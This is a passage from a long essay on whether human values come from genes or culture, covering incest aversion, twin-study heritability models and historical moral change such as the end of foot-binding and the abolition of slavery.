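The philosopher Neven Sesardić has tried to explain how the aversion could lead to a rule against incest. He suggests that people may not know what causes their aversion, so they explain it with the nearest familiar category and conclude that the problem is kinship. Cofnas replies that "brother" and "sister" may be familiar categories partly because societies already have rules about them. Sesardić's suggestion is still plausible, since everyone can see who gives birth to whom, but it doesn't explain why people condemn strangers who commit incest.

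Only weak evidence supports the idea that disgust creates moral disapproval and so links innate drives to moral values. In one experiment, researchers hypnotised people to feel disgust at a particular word and then had them read about a student who chose topics for discussion. On a scale where 100 meant extremely wrong, the average rating was 14 when the story contained the word and 2.7 when it didn't. Most people also find eating pig brains disgusting but not immoral.

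The Israeli kibbutzim provide a more direct test. They used to raise children from birth in groups of about 15 unrelated peers, and the children spent at most three hours a day with their parents and siblings. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed people raised this way. In their first study, those who had lived with their peers longer were no more likely to think it wrong for two members of such a group to have sex or marry. In the second, participants ranked ten acts from most to least wrong, and those who had lived with their peers longer ranked sex between peers as somewhat worse. The correlation was 0.34, so time spent together accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in this ranking.

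Cofnas points out that sex between peers had an average rank of 8.86, close to converting to another religion, which participants considered the least wrong, while sex between a brother and sister had an average rank of 3.76. Participants had spent far more of their childhood with their peers than with their siblings, so if the aversion had produced their moral views, they should have condemned sex between peers at least as strongly. The aversion between kibbutz peers is itself in doubt. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people from kibbutzim, a third reported strong attraction to at least one member of their group, and almost nobody reported aversion.

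Rules about incest have also varied more than an innate prohibition would suggest. Many traditional societies had no norm about sex between siblings. Commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred brother-sister marriage for at least two and a half centuries, and Zoroastrian authorities encouraged it, along with marriage between parents and children, for about 1,500 years.

Cofnas thinks that many societies forbade incest because they noticed that it produced unhealthy children. The anthropologist William Durham examined records of 60 cultures and found 40 in which people said that incest had bad consequences, such as execution or punishment by the gods. In 20 of these, people mentioned unhealthy offspring. Cofnas's idea would explain why the rule is about relatives and why it applies to everyone, because a small community might have to support a disabled child whoever the parents were.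 But people can invent a reason for a rule they already have, so the records don't show whether the reason or the rule came first.

### What an innate theme fixes

Cofnas thinks there are limits to the values culture can instill. He suggests that people have evolved a disposition to acquire a few general norms, such as a ban on indiscriminate violence within the group, because all human societies have enforced them for so long. Other innate preferences affect norms less directly. People with the power to make rules tend to make ones that suit their own desires, and rules that frustrate many people's impulses are harder to maintain. Sexual aversion to childhood companions probably helps a ban on sibling marriage last, because most people don't want to do what it forbids.

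Carruthers points out that an innate trait can be a default that experience changes, or a bias that people can overcome with effort. Bitter tastes are unpleasant from birth, yet people learn to enjoy them. In the same way, an innate moral theme would make some rules likely without making them certain. Such themes might lead us to expect a society to protect property, honour parents and restrict marriage between close relatives, but we would still have to ask its members who may own land, when a son may disobey his father and which relatives count as close. A short list of such themes would add little to a compact generator.

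In the late sixth century, Pope Gregory I justified a ban on marriage between first cousins by saying that their children could not thrive. Some historians suspect the Church had another motive, because the ban was one of several that made people more likely to die without heirs, and the Church inherited their property when they did. Neither reason has anything to do with whether the cousins grew up together. A modern European who dislikes the idea of marrying a cousin she has met only twice probably owes that feeling to the Church's rule.

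## What heritability can and cannot show

Europeans who live under the same rule about cousin marriage still differ in how much such a marriage would bother them, and genes probably explain part of that difference. Behaviour geneticists have found genetic influence on nearly every psychological trait they have measured, including political, religious and moral attitudes. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that these findings count against Shard Theory and any other view that people learn most of their values.

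### Miller's argument and the replies

Miller mainly disputes Pope and Turner's assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random, which he calls a relatively "Blank Slate" view. He argues that if it were right, people's values would differ mainly because of their upbringing and culture, and genes would matter less as children grew up. He cites evidence against both predictions. Twin and adoption studies attribute a moderate share of the differences in many values to genes, and little to the home. In a study of children aged two to seven, the heritability of helpful behaviour rose with age while the influence of the home fell.

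Pope replied that he already expected genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He described Shard Theory as mostly a claim about how genes influence values, which rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Byrnes explained how heritability could rise with age even if people learn their values. In his example, Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she doesn't hold them as a child because she is sheltered and never hears them. By adulthood she has met people who argue for these ideas, and she finds their arguments more appealing than most people do.

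Alice's authoritarianism is heritable, but she learned it from others. A few innate drives that vary in strength from person to person could make many learned values heritable, so Miller's evidence doesn't show that the generator is large. Byrnes's explanation is incomplete, though, because he calls it an open question what kind of innate reward would draw anyone towards authoritarianism.

Other readers objected to what Miller inferred about culture. He had described the shared family environment as everything that children in the same household and culture experience together. One commenter pointed out that twin studies nearly always take place within a single culture. These studies measure only the differences between people, and a norm that reaches every family in the study changes the average but not those differences. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, another commenter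 thought that human values were largely genetic but told Miller that his statistic couldn't support his conclusion. Miller asked what measure would be better, and the commenter had none ready to suggest.

### How twin studies estimate heritability

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that is due to genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have virtually the same genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. They measure the trait in many pairs of each kind and calculate the correlation between twins, called r<sub>MZ</sub> for identical (monozygotic) pairs and r<sub>DZ</sub> for fraternal (dizygotic) pairs.

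The standard model divides the variance into three shares that add up to 1:

- A is the share due to genes whose effects simply add up.
- C is the share due to the shared, or "common", environment, meaning whatever non-genetic influence makes people raised in the same family alike.
- E is everything else, including experiences that only one twin has and errors in measurement.

Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common. Fraternal twins have half of A and all of C in common. So:

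r<sub>MZ</sub> = A + C

r<sub>DZ</sub> = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A, and the other shares follow from that:

A = 2(r<sub>MZ</sub> − r<sub>DZ</sub>)

C = 2r<sub>DZ</sub> − r<sub>MZ</sub>

E = 1 − r<sub>MZ</sub>

If identical twins correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins at 0.4, for example, A is 0.4, C is 0.2 and E is 0.4.

The formulas assume that fraternal twins grow up in environments as similar as those of identical twins. If people treat identical twins more alike because they are identical, the model counts the extra resemblance as genetic. In *Heritability*, Byrnes explains that this assumption requires less than it seems to. Suppose parents are strict with strong-willed children, and identical twins are treated alike because they are equally strong-willed. Their genes then affect them through their parents, which counts as heritability by definition.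 A better test uses parents who are mistaken about which kind of twins they have, and such tests generally support the assumption.

But models that include more kinds of relatives can give a different answer. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes an analysis of IQ that added adoptees, foster parents and other relatives to the twins. Heritability was 0.56 using twins alone and 0.33 in the full model, which attributed another 0.27 to cultural transmission. The heritability estimate fell partly because the full model estimated that identical and fraternal twins did not have equally similar environments. IQ isn't a value, but twin estimates for values could be too high for the same reason.

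People often marry someone with similar politics or religion, which can bias the results in the opposite direction. If the similarity is partly genetic, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genes, so the model will underestimate A and overestimate C. Genes may also act in combination, and fraternal twins share only about a quarter of all pairs of genes. Suppose such pairs accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in a trait and the shared environment for none. Identical twins would correlate at 0.4 and fraternal twins at 0.1, so the model would estimate A as 0.6 and C as −0.2. A share of variance cannot be negative, so researchers would know that the model was wrong. But if there were also a real family effect of 0.2, the model would estimate C as zero, which is plausible but wrong. Byrnes thinks that combined effects are important for personality and much of behaviour,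 so he trusts adoption studies more than twin studies for estimating C.

### Estimates for values

Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined nearly all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, which covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs. The average heritability was 49 per cent. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable, according to a 2021 review cited by Miller. In 1990, Niels Waller and colleagues found that genes accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in people's interest in religious activities, such as going to services, and 41 per cent of the variation in their interest in religious occupations. An earlier study found that attitudes to nudist camps, computerised music and pyjama parties were also heritable.

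Psychologists who study values often follow Shalom Schwartz in treating them as abstract goals that affect people's choices. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of such values and sorted the values into four broad groups. In one study, 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11, and many of their parents, rated eight core values. Children resembled their parents mainly because of shared genes, and most of the variation came from influences that family members did not share.

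These results fit poorly with how psychologists usually explain values. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam note in *Values in Middle Childhood* that theories of value development often attribute values to culture and the family. *Beyond culture and the family* discusses a possible discrepancy between the twin findings and research on how adults pass values on to children. If parents taught their own values effectively, and those values differed between families, C should be large.

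But a small C is evidence against the influence of the family, not the influence of culture. This distinction is especially important because the twins studied come from a narrow range of societies. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna report in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* that 94 per cent of the twin pairs in Polderman's analysis came from Western populations, 4 per cent from China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and 2 per cent from the rest of the world. There has been little twin research in most of the societies where anthropologists have found the most unusual norms.

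### Arms, languages and two imaginary societies

Byrnes uses the number of arms a person has to show that heritability does not measure how innate a trait is. Genes build arms, but nearly everyone has two, and most people with fewer have probably had an accident. Differences in the number of arms therefore have little to do with genetic differences, and the heritability is low. Native language also has a heritability of about zero. Twins who grow up together learn the same language whether they are identical or fraternal, so both correlations are 1, which makes A zero and C 1. Both traits have low heritability, even though they differ greatly in how much they depend on learning.

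Heritability, like F<sub>ST</sub>, is undefined for a norm that everyone accepts, and it can fail to reflect a norm's influence even when people within a society disagree. In a hypothetical example, researchers measure disapproval of cousin marriage in two societies of equal size. In each society the variance is 1, half of it genetic and half due to individual experience. The societies' averages differ by 2 units, entirely because their ancestors handed down different rules. Identical twins in each society correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, so a twin study in either society would yield a heritability of 0.5 and no effect of the shared environment, and would not detect the rule's influence.

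Now suppose a researcher pools the data. Each society's average is 1 unit from the overall average, which adds 1² = 1 to the variance and makes the total 2. The genetic variance is still 0.5, so heritability falls to 0.25. The difference between the societies accounts for half of the total variance, and it appears as C because both twins in every pair live in the same society.

| Sample | r<sub>MZ</sub> | r<sub>DZ</sub> | A | C | E |
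|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either society alone | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both societies together | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Nobody's genes or upbringing changed between the two rows, and both sets of figures are correct for their own population. Neither set measures how much of people's disapproval came from culture.

The gap between these societies is much larger than most real gaps between societies. If only 12 per cent of the variance lay between groups, as with offers in the ultimatum game, pooling the groups would reduce heritability from 0.50 to only 0.44. So Miller could fairly say that for many attitudes the estimate would change little in a more international sample. The estimate would still not reflect whatever all the groups had learned in common, or any rule that only one of them had.

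Heritability can also rise while culture's influence grows. House and colleagues found that children's sharing becomes more like that of local adults during middle childhood, and Miller cites rising heritability of helpful behaviour in younger children. These findings would be compatible even if they concerned children of the same age. If all the children in a town moved towards the town's norm, culture would change their average, but the remaining differences between them might be mostly genetic.

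### Genetic effects that depend on other people

The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that despised red-haired children, where their mothers failed to feed them, other children bullied them, and schools discriminated against them. These children would probably grow up with low IQ scores, and genes for red hair would look like genes for IQ. A twin study would count the damage as genetic, because identical twins have the same hair colour and would suffer the same treatment. The heritability estimate would accurately describe that society, but it would fall sharply if people treated red-haired children differently.

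Kenneth Kendler and colleagues asked 2,315 pairs of twins about stressful events in the past year, and genes accounted for about 33 per cent of the variation in having been robbed or assaulted. Genes may affect this risk indirectly, by influencing whether someone likes going out late or takes risks, and how dangerous that is depends on the city. The same could be true of values. If a naturally sociable child joins more clubs and picks up the clubs' values, a twin study will attribute some of the result to genes, even though the child learned the values from other members.

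Culture can even determine whether a genetic tendency makes a behaviour more or less likely. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, a tendency to conform makes teenagers more likely to go to college in some households and less likely in others. The standard twin model counts both effects as genetic. Byrnes reports an argument that such interactions are rare, based partly on an adoption study of education in which the effects of biological and adoptive parents simply added up. But that study compared families within one society. Across societies, conformists would presumably hold the local view of cousin marriage more strongly than their neighbours do, whether that view is for or against it. Twin studies in a society that favours cousin marriage and one that condemns it might find the same heritability, and comparing families within either society would not show that the genes had opposite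 effects.

Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA by adding up the tiny effects of many variants. For some traits this gives a much lower figure than twin studies do. Byrnes contrasts twin estimates of around 50 per cent with DNA estimates of 5 per cent or less. He attributes most of the gap for height, and probably IQ, to the limitations of current DNA studies, such as their trouble with rare variants. For personality, he thinks the main reason is that genes act in combination. Some of the gap could also arise because the twin estimates are too high. The evidence on values is thin, and Miller agreed in 2022 that there weren't yet very good genome-wide studies of political, religious and moral ideology.

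In DNA studies, the effects of culture may also look like effects of genes. People with different ancestors often have different customs, so a genetic variant can accompany a custom without causing it. Uchiyama and colleagues report that genetic scores derived from people of European ancestry have an effect size in people of African ancestry only 42 per cent as large as in Europeans, though differences in the genomes themselves could explain some of that. Comparing siblings removes much of the confusion, because they have the same ancestors and chance decides which of a parent's genes each one gets. It wouldn't help with Jencks's society, however, where a red-haired girl would still do worse than her dark-haired sister because of her genes.

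### How culture masks and unmasks genes

Uchiyama and colleagues argue that culture changes heritability in ways that researchers can partly predict. Their main example is skin cancer. Pale skin burns easily, so genes for pigmentation affect a person's risk, and they matter more in a sunny place where nobody uses sunscreen than in a cloudier city. Sunscreen, hats and shade mask the genes' effect by reducing it. Tanning salons would unmask it, because they expose people to radiation that harms pale skin more. The heritability of skin cancer should be highest where people's skin colour varies, their habits are alike and the sun is strong. Uchiyama and colleagues know of no study that has tested this, and they conclude that skin cancer has no single heritability.

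Stefan Samuelsson and colleagues gave twins tests of reading and spelling. In Australia, heritability was 0.84 in kindergarten and 0.80 in the first year of school. Among Swedish and Norwegian twins, it was 0.33 in kindergarten and 0.79 a year later. Australian kindergartens taught reading, while Scandinavian ones left it until the first year of school. Until then, how well a Scandinavian child could read depended largely on whether somebody at home had taught them. Once every child had lessons, differences between homes mattered less, and the estimated effect of the shared environment fell by almost as much as heritability rose. The children had learned to read from other people at both ages, and their reading became more heritable because more of them were being taught.

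The number of children people have is an example closer to values. Its heritability in the United States rose a great deal in the mid-20th century. Uchiyama and colleagues think this was because new social values made a wider range of choices acceptable. When everybody expects a woman to marry young and have several children, her own inclinations make less difference. The researchers expect that a rigid norm about childbearing, or a one-child policy, would hide genetic differences again.

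Waring, Wood and Xue, in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, a commentary on the paper, write heritability as

V<sub>G</sub> ÷ (V<sub>G</sub> + V<sub>C</sub> + V<sub>E</sub>)

where the three terms are the variation due to genes, culture and the rest of the environment. Suppose they are 2, 1 and 1, so that heritability is 0.5. If everyone adopted the same customs, V<sub>C</sub> would fall to 0 and heritability would rise to 0.67. If a new custom instead halved the effect of the genes and left the other terms alone, heritability would fall to 0.33. Culture has become more powerful in both cases.

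Uchiyama and colleagues expect traits that people can learn from each other to be more heritable, on average, in culturally uniform societies, but they add that masking can reverse this pattern. The theory is therefore hard to test unless researchers decide beforehand whether a custom masks or unmasks genetic differences. Hidden divisions within a country make testing harder still, because a national sample may combine groups with quite different customs.

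Waring and colleagues object that culture doesn't always make people more alike. Specialisation gives members of the same society different skills and habits, which increases V<sub>C</sub>. Medicine weakens the effect of genes for immunity but makes health depend more on the health system a person can use. They predict that heritability will decline over the long term and that natural selection will therefore have less effect on people. Their evidence is mainly that human technology and institutions have grown more complex, which is not direct evidence that heritability has declined. Reading and family size also show that cultural change can increase heritability.

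The journal published 29 commentaries, some with blunt titles such as *Measuring heritability: Why bother?* Others are more favourable to genetics. *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022) emphasises that better measures of culture could reveal more of genes' effects on behaviour. That seems right, since a researcher who knew which children had reading lessons could compare children with similar teaching and see what genes contributed. Racine (2022), in *The implications of the cultural evolution of heritability for evolutionary psychology*, extends the analysis to theories of what natural selection built into the mind.

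### What small family effects show

Heritability can't measure culture's share, but twin and adoption studies provide evidence about who passes culture on. Byrnes reports that adopted siblings hardly resemble each other in adult personality more than strangers do. They usually grew up with the same rules about television, the same school district and the same parental temper, so none of these can have much consistent effect on adult personality. Children also resemble their parents in values mainly through shared genes, which suggests that lecturing children about honesty more than other parents do probably has little effect on the values they hold as adults.

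Heritability studies can show only the effects of differences that are fairly common among the families studied. Adoption agencies don't place children at random, and few of the families are desperately poor or violent. Byrnes notes that international adoption from a poor country to a rich one raises adult IQ. If nearly all parents teach their children not to steal, the studies can't show what would happen to a child whose parents didn't.

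A small C can also hide a moderate parental influence. Suppose adopted children took on 30 per cent of whatever made their adoptive parents' values differ from the average. If the values of parents and children vary equally, each child's values would correlate with the parents' at 0.3. Two adopted children in the same family would resemble each other only because each resembled the parents, so their values would correlate at just 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A researcher might call a C of 0.09 negligible even though the parents had passed on 30 per cent of their difference from the average.

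If ordinary differences between families matter little, most of what culture contributes must come from things that nearly all families provide, or from people outside the family. For example, children whose parents moved from another region tend to pick up their friends' accents. Uchiyama and colleagues describe a two-stage model of learning in which young children learn mainly from their parents, and older ones increasingly from other children and other adults. This fits the way immigrants' descendants partly converge towards the people around them.

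The evidence that friends in particular shape values is weaker. Siblings often share a school and a neighbourhood, so if these had large effects on their values, C would be large. Friends whom only one sibling has would contribute to E, which is often about half of the variance. But E also contains measurement error and luck, and studies that measured differences in siblings' friends, teachers and treatment by their parents have found no effects distinguishable from zero. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer calls this the "gloomy prospect" for anyone who hopes to explain why people differ. The effects of influences shared by a whole society are harder to rule out, because they don't contribute to the variance within it.

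### Which religion and how religious

The shared environment does have large effects on some values, particularly those tied to group affiliation. Lindon Eaves and colleagues found in 1990 that upbringing strongly influences which religion people belong to. It seems to have less influence on how religious they are, since Waller's estimates suggest that interest in religious activities is heritable. Peter Hatemi and Rose McDermott similarly reported in 2012 that the shared environment strongly affected which party people identified with, but not where they stood between liberal and conservative.

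Byrnes attributes this to defaults set in childhood. People pick up a party or a religion where they grow up, and many never change it. American parties are broad enough for members to find a position that suits their temperament, which depends more on their genes. Byrnes suspects that the default often comes from friends and the local community, though parents have some control over it by choosing where to live.

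A value can be heritable even when its content comes from culture. Researchers measure how conservative people are by asking about particular issues, and those issues come from the society people live in. One study found that attitudes to nudist camps were heritable. People probably inherit a general tendency, such as unease about breaking conventions, rather than a specific dislike of nudist camps, and apply it to whatever is unconventional at the time. Someone with the same tendency in another century might have objected to women riding bicycles.

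The tendency may take little information to describe. A religion takes much more, because it includes scriptures, rituals and rules about food and marriage. These are the same for lukewarm and fervent believers. Miller is right that genes help to explain who becomes fervent. But identical twins raised apart, one in a Catholic family in Boston and the other in a Muslim family in Muscat, might well turn out equally devout and would probably still disagree about whether it is wrong to marry a cousin.

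## Rapid moral change as evidence

Another way to separate the effects of genes from those of culture is to compare the same society at two dates. The genetic make-up of a large population usually changes very little from one generation to the next, but some moral views change within a lifetime. If most people in a country come to accept something that most of their parents rejected, the argument goes, the specific views that changed can't have come from genes.

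### How fast selection could work

Animal breeders use a simple formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how quickly selection can change a trait:

R = h² × S

S is how much the average of the animals chosen as parents exceeds the whole population's. The heritability, h², here counts only genes whose effects add up. R is how much the offspring's average will exceed the previous generation's. If a farmer breeds only from sheep whose fleeces average 1 kg heavier than the flock's, and heritability is 0.4, the next generation's fleeces should average about 0.4 kg heavier.

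The same calculation works for opinions. According to Gallup (2025), 27 per cent of American adults said in 1996 that the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, and 70 per cent said so in 2021. Suppose these attitudes follow a bell curve, and people say yes if they are above a certain point on it. That point was 0.61 standard deviations above the average in 1996 and 0.52 below it in 2021, so the average moved by about 1.14 standard deviations in 25 years, roughly one generation.

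With a heritability of 0.4, which is typical of political values, parents' average support would have to be about 2.84 standard deviations above the population average. That would happen only if the most supportive 1 in 170 Americans had all the children. Even if heritability were 1, the highest possible value, the least supportive 69 per cent would have had to remain childless. Under more realistic conditions, selection would have had little effect. If supporters in 1996 had had twice as many children as everyone else, support in the next generation would have been about 31 per cent at a heritability of 0.4.

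The poll figures are imprecise. Gallup changed the wording of its question over the years, and in 2005 the support it measured rose from 28 to 39 per cent in about six weeks. But even if support in 1996 had really been 37 per cent, selection could explain the later rise only if roughly the most supportive 4 per cent had been the only people to become parents, which is still absurd. Everyone aged 43 or over in 2021 was also already an adult in 1996, so most of the generation that selection would have had to replace was still being polled.

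Support for same-sex marriage has since fallen. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts it at 65 per cent in May 2026, down from 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Most of the decline was among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent. Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* reports that an Economist/YouGov poll that July found 54 per cent in favour, 32 per cent against and 13 per cent unsure. Opposition was also 32 per cent in Gallup's poll, so the two differ mainly in how many people gave no opinion. Genes can't explain an 18-point fall among Republicans in four years either, although some of the fall may come from changes in who calls themselves a Republican.

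The calculation rules out natural selection, but it doesn't establish that culture was responsible. Height is one of the most heritable human traits, yet the average height of South Korean women rose by about 20 cm over the 20th century. Their genes hardly changed, and height isn't learned. Better food and health probably explain most of the increase. Moral views could likewise change because people's circumstances changed.

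### Changing minds and changing generations

Public opinion can change because individuals change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Someone who changes their mind keeps the same genes, so natural selection could at most contribute to differences between generations.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, estimated how much of the rise in Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations came from change within generations and how much from younger generations replacing older ones. They used answers from 39,772 people in the General Social Survey, which has asked about sexual relations between adults of the same sex since 1973. The share who said such relations were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in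 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller calculated how acceptance varied with survey year among people born at the same time, and with birth year among people surveyed at the same time. Change within generations accounted for 58 per cent of the rise, and the replacement of older generations for 37 per cent. Between 2002 and 2018, change within generations accounted for 79 per cent of the rise.

The sociologist Dawn Baunach found that generational replacement explained only about a third of the change in attitudes toward same-sex marriage. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020) also attributes the rise in support mainly to people of all ages changing their views. In Pew Research Center polls cited in The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes*, support rose between 2003 and 2013 from 17 to 31 per cent among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51 to 70 per cent among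 those born after 1980.

The two processes can work in opposite directions. From 1973 to 1991, each new generation was more accepting than the last, but people within every generation became less accepting over time. These trends nearly cancelled out, so overall acceptance rose by only 3.5 percentage points, a total that hides how much attitudes were changing.

The General Social Survey usually interviews different people each time, so these studies can't follow individuals. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used a part of the survey that interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Someone whose answer changes between the first and second interviews should usually keep the new answer in the third if they have really changed their mind, but should be about as likely to return to the old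 answer as to keep the new one if the change came from a passing mood or a mistake.

Of the 183 questions that Kiley and Vaisey examined, about 40 per cent showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed little. For example, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. If these changes had been random, about 129 of those people would have given the new answer again, and 147 did, so there was evidence of lasting change in only about 18. Gay rights were an exception, because all six questions about them showed lasting change. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a great deal in those years, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

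A later analysis found even less lasting change. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, treated each question in each of three groups of respondents as a separate case. A model of fixed opinions fitted the data better in 71 per cent of cases, a model of lasting change fitted better in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. Their method can detect that some people changed their minds but not how many, and their data cover only four years of each person's life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer studies and disputes the view that lasting change is rare in adults.

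Sripada and Stich suggested that people may gradually stop acquiring norms after adolescence. Most of these results fit that idea, but answers to the gay-rights questions show that adults can still adopt a new moral view when the whole country is arguing about it. Adults don't all move in the same direction, however. Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* describes another study that interviewed people in 2006 and again later. Of those who had rejected a restrictive definition of marriage in 2006, 28 per cent accepted one in the later interview, and enough people had moved the other way to leave the totals unchanged.

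### The end of foot-binding

For roughly a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. A woman of the household bent a young girl's toes under the sole and kept the foot tightly bandaged for years, so that it stayed a few inches long. This was extremely painful and often left her unable to walk far. China's Manchu emperors tried to ban footbinding in the 17th century, with little success, but in the early 20th century the practice disappeared from many places within a generation. In Ding county, south of Beijing, it went from nearly universal among women born before 1890 to nearly nonexistent among girls born after 1919.

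The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained in 1996 how foot-binding could last so long and then end so quickly. He argued that parents bound their daughters' feet mainly because other families expected it of a bride. A family that stopped while every other family continued would spoil its daughter's chances of marriage, and a family that started when no other family did it would only hurt her. Either situation could therefore sustain itself, and parents could go on binding feet even if they would all have preferred that no one did it.

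The solution was for many families to stop foot-binding together. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise was essential because it guaranteed the daughters would have husbands. The associations also publicised the advantages of natural feet and pointed out that other countries did not bind feet.

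If Mackie is right, parents' deepest values may have changed much less than how they treated their daughters. They wanted their daughters to marry well both before and after the reform, but a girl no longer needed bound feet to do so. Other values probably changed, since many people had admired small feet and considered them a sign of respectability. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah emphasises national honour, because educated reformers came to feel that the custom disgraced China in the eyes of the world.

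The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates propose an economic explanation for foot-binding. They interviewed elderly women in rural China and concluded that binding kept young girls sitting at home, where they spun yarn and did other handwork. When factories began to produce cheaper yarn, both this work and the binding lost their value. This might explain why the custom ended earlier in some villages than in others. The demand for handwork may also explain why parents wanted to keep a girl at her work, but it doesn't explain why they bound her feet to do so, since girls in many countries have spun yarn with unbound feet.

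### The abolition of slavery

Slavery existed in most large agricultural societies, and for most of history few people argued for abolishing it everywhere. Quakers, members of a small Protestant sect, were among the first to campaign against it. Philadelphia's Quakers began to act against slaveholding members in 1758 and expelled those who persisted after 1776. In 1787, nine of the twelve founders of the London committee against the slave trade were Quakers. In 1792, Parliament received several hundred petitions against the trade, with nearly 400,000 signatures in total. It banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the British Empire.

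The historian Christopher Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British campaign against the slave trade might easily not have happened. Many people in Britain had long disliked slavery without acting against it, so he thinks historians need to explain the campaign more than the dislike. He thinks the American Revolution is a large part of the explanation. During the war, Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after losing it, the British could recover their moral standing by opposing the slave trade. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, slave owners in Virginia and Jamaica could have defended slavery together.

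In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill relies on Brown's work to argue that abolition was far from inevitable and that slavery could have survived in a technologically advanced world. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that belief in human equality may have succeeded partly because Christians who believed that God cared about distant peoples felt obliged to convert them, by persuasion or by force, and so spread the belief. They also point out that hardly anyone has tested whether a society can keep believing in universal equality for a century or two without a religion that teaches it.

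Christianity can't be the whole explanation, because most Christians accepted slavery for well over a thousand years and slaveholders quoted the Bible to defend it. Something more local must have turned such an old doctrine into a campaign, which makes Brown's view more plausible.

The simple claim that Britain turned against slavery because it no longer paid does not fit the evidence well. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies became less important. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies and the slave trade were still thriving when Parliament banned the trade. Abolition was also expensive. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, and the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate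 that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income every year for 60 years. Economic change may still have weakened the defenders of slavery.

As an alternative to contingency, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that many cultures have converged on liberal values because people have come to recognise that these values are objectively correct. Cofnas agrees that there has been a trend towards liberalism but attributes it to self-interest and to the greater empathy people feel in safe, prosperous societies. Both explanations imply that slavery would probably have ended eventually, even without the Quakers.

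Nearly every country has now outlawed slavery, but these countries did not decide independently. Britain used its navy, treaties and colonial power to make others give up the slave trade, so counting each country as separate evidence for that view would repeat the mistake Galton warned about. The Dutch had been richer per head than the British for much of the 17th and 18th centuries, yet they had no comparable mass movement against slavery and kept it in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

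The best evidence against strong contingency comes from the resistance of enslaved people. Those in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791 and forced the French authorities to end slavery there two years later. Enslaved people resisted in many other places too, and they recognized their own suffering without Quaker teaching. Such resistance would probably occur in any human society. However, refusing to be a slave is different from believing that nobody should be one, and that belief is much rarer in history. This suggests that opposition to slavery was likely to arise somewhere, but that a successful movement to end it everywhere depended much more on events.

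### New facts or new values

Perhaps people's values stayed the same in these cases and only their factual beliefs changed. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of leaded petrol. Politicians who disagreed about regulation could still agree to restrict leaded petrol once they learned that it damaged children's brains, because none of them had wanted children to be harmed. Similarly, someone might accept same-sex marriage after learning that gay couples live much as other couples do, or turn against slavery after learning what happened on slave ships.

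When Pew asked people who had changed their minds about same-sex marriage why they had done so, about a third said they knew someone who was gay. About a quarter mentioned getting older, becoming more open or thinking about it more. People's explanations of their own opinions are not very reliable, though, and *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) notes there is little evidence about what changed people's views.

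John Newton, who captained a slave ship, had a religious conversion in 1748 but kept working in the slave trade until 1754, and he published his attack on it only in 1788. By then he had known for decades what happened on the ships, so new facts can't explain his change of mind. He had come to judge the same facts differently, and by 1788 many people around him were doing so too.

Even where factual beliefs changed, people usually got the new ones from others. Few Britons had seen a slave ship, but many had seen the abolitionists' printed diagram of one. Any explanation of their opposition to slavery would have to include the diagram. The objection is stronger if the question is what people ultimately care about, because someone could see the diagram and reject slavery without acquiring a new ultimate value.

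### Wealth, safety and diverging countries

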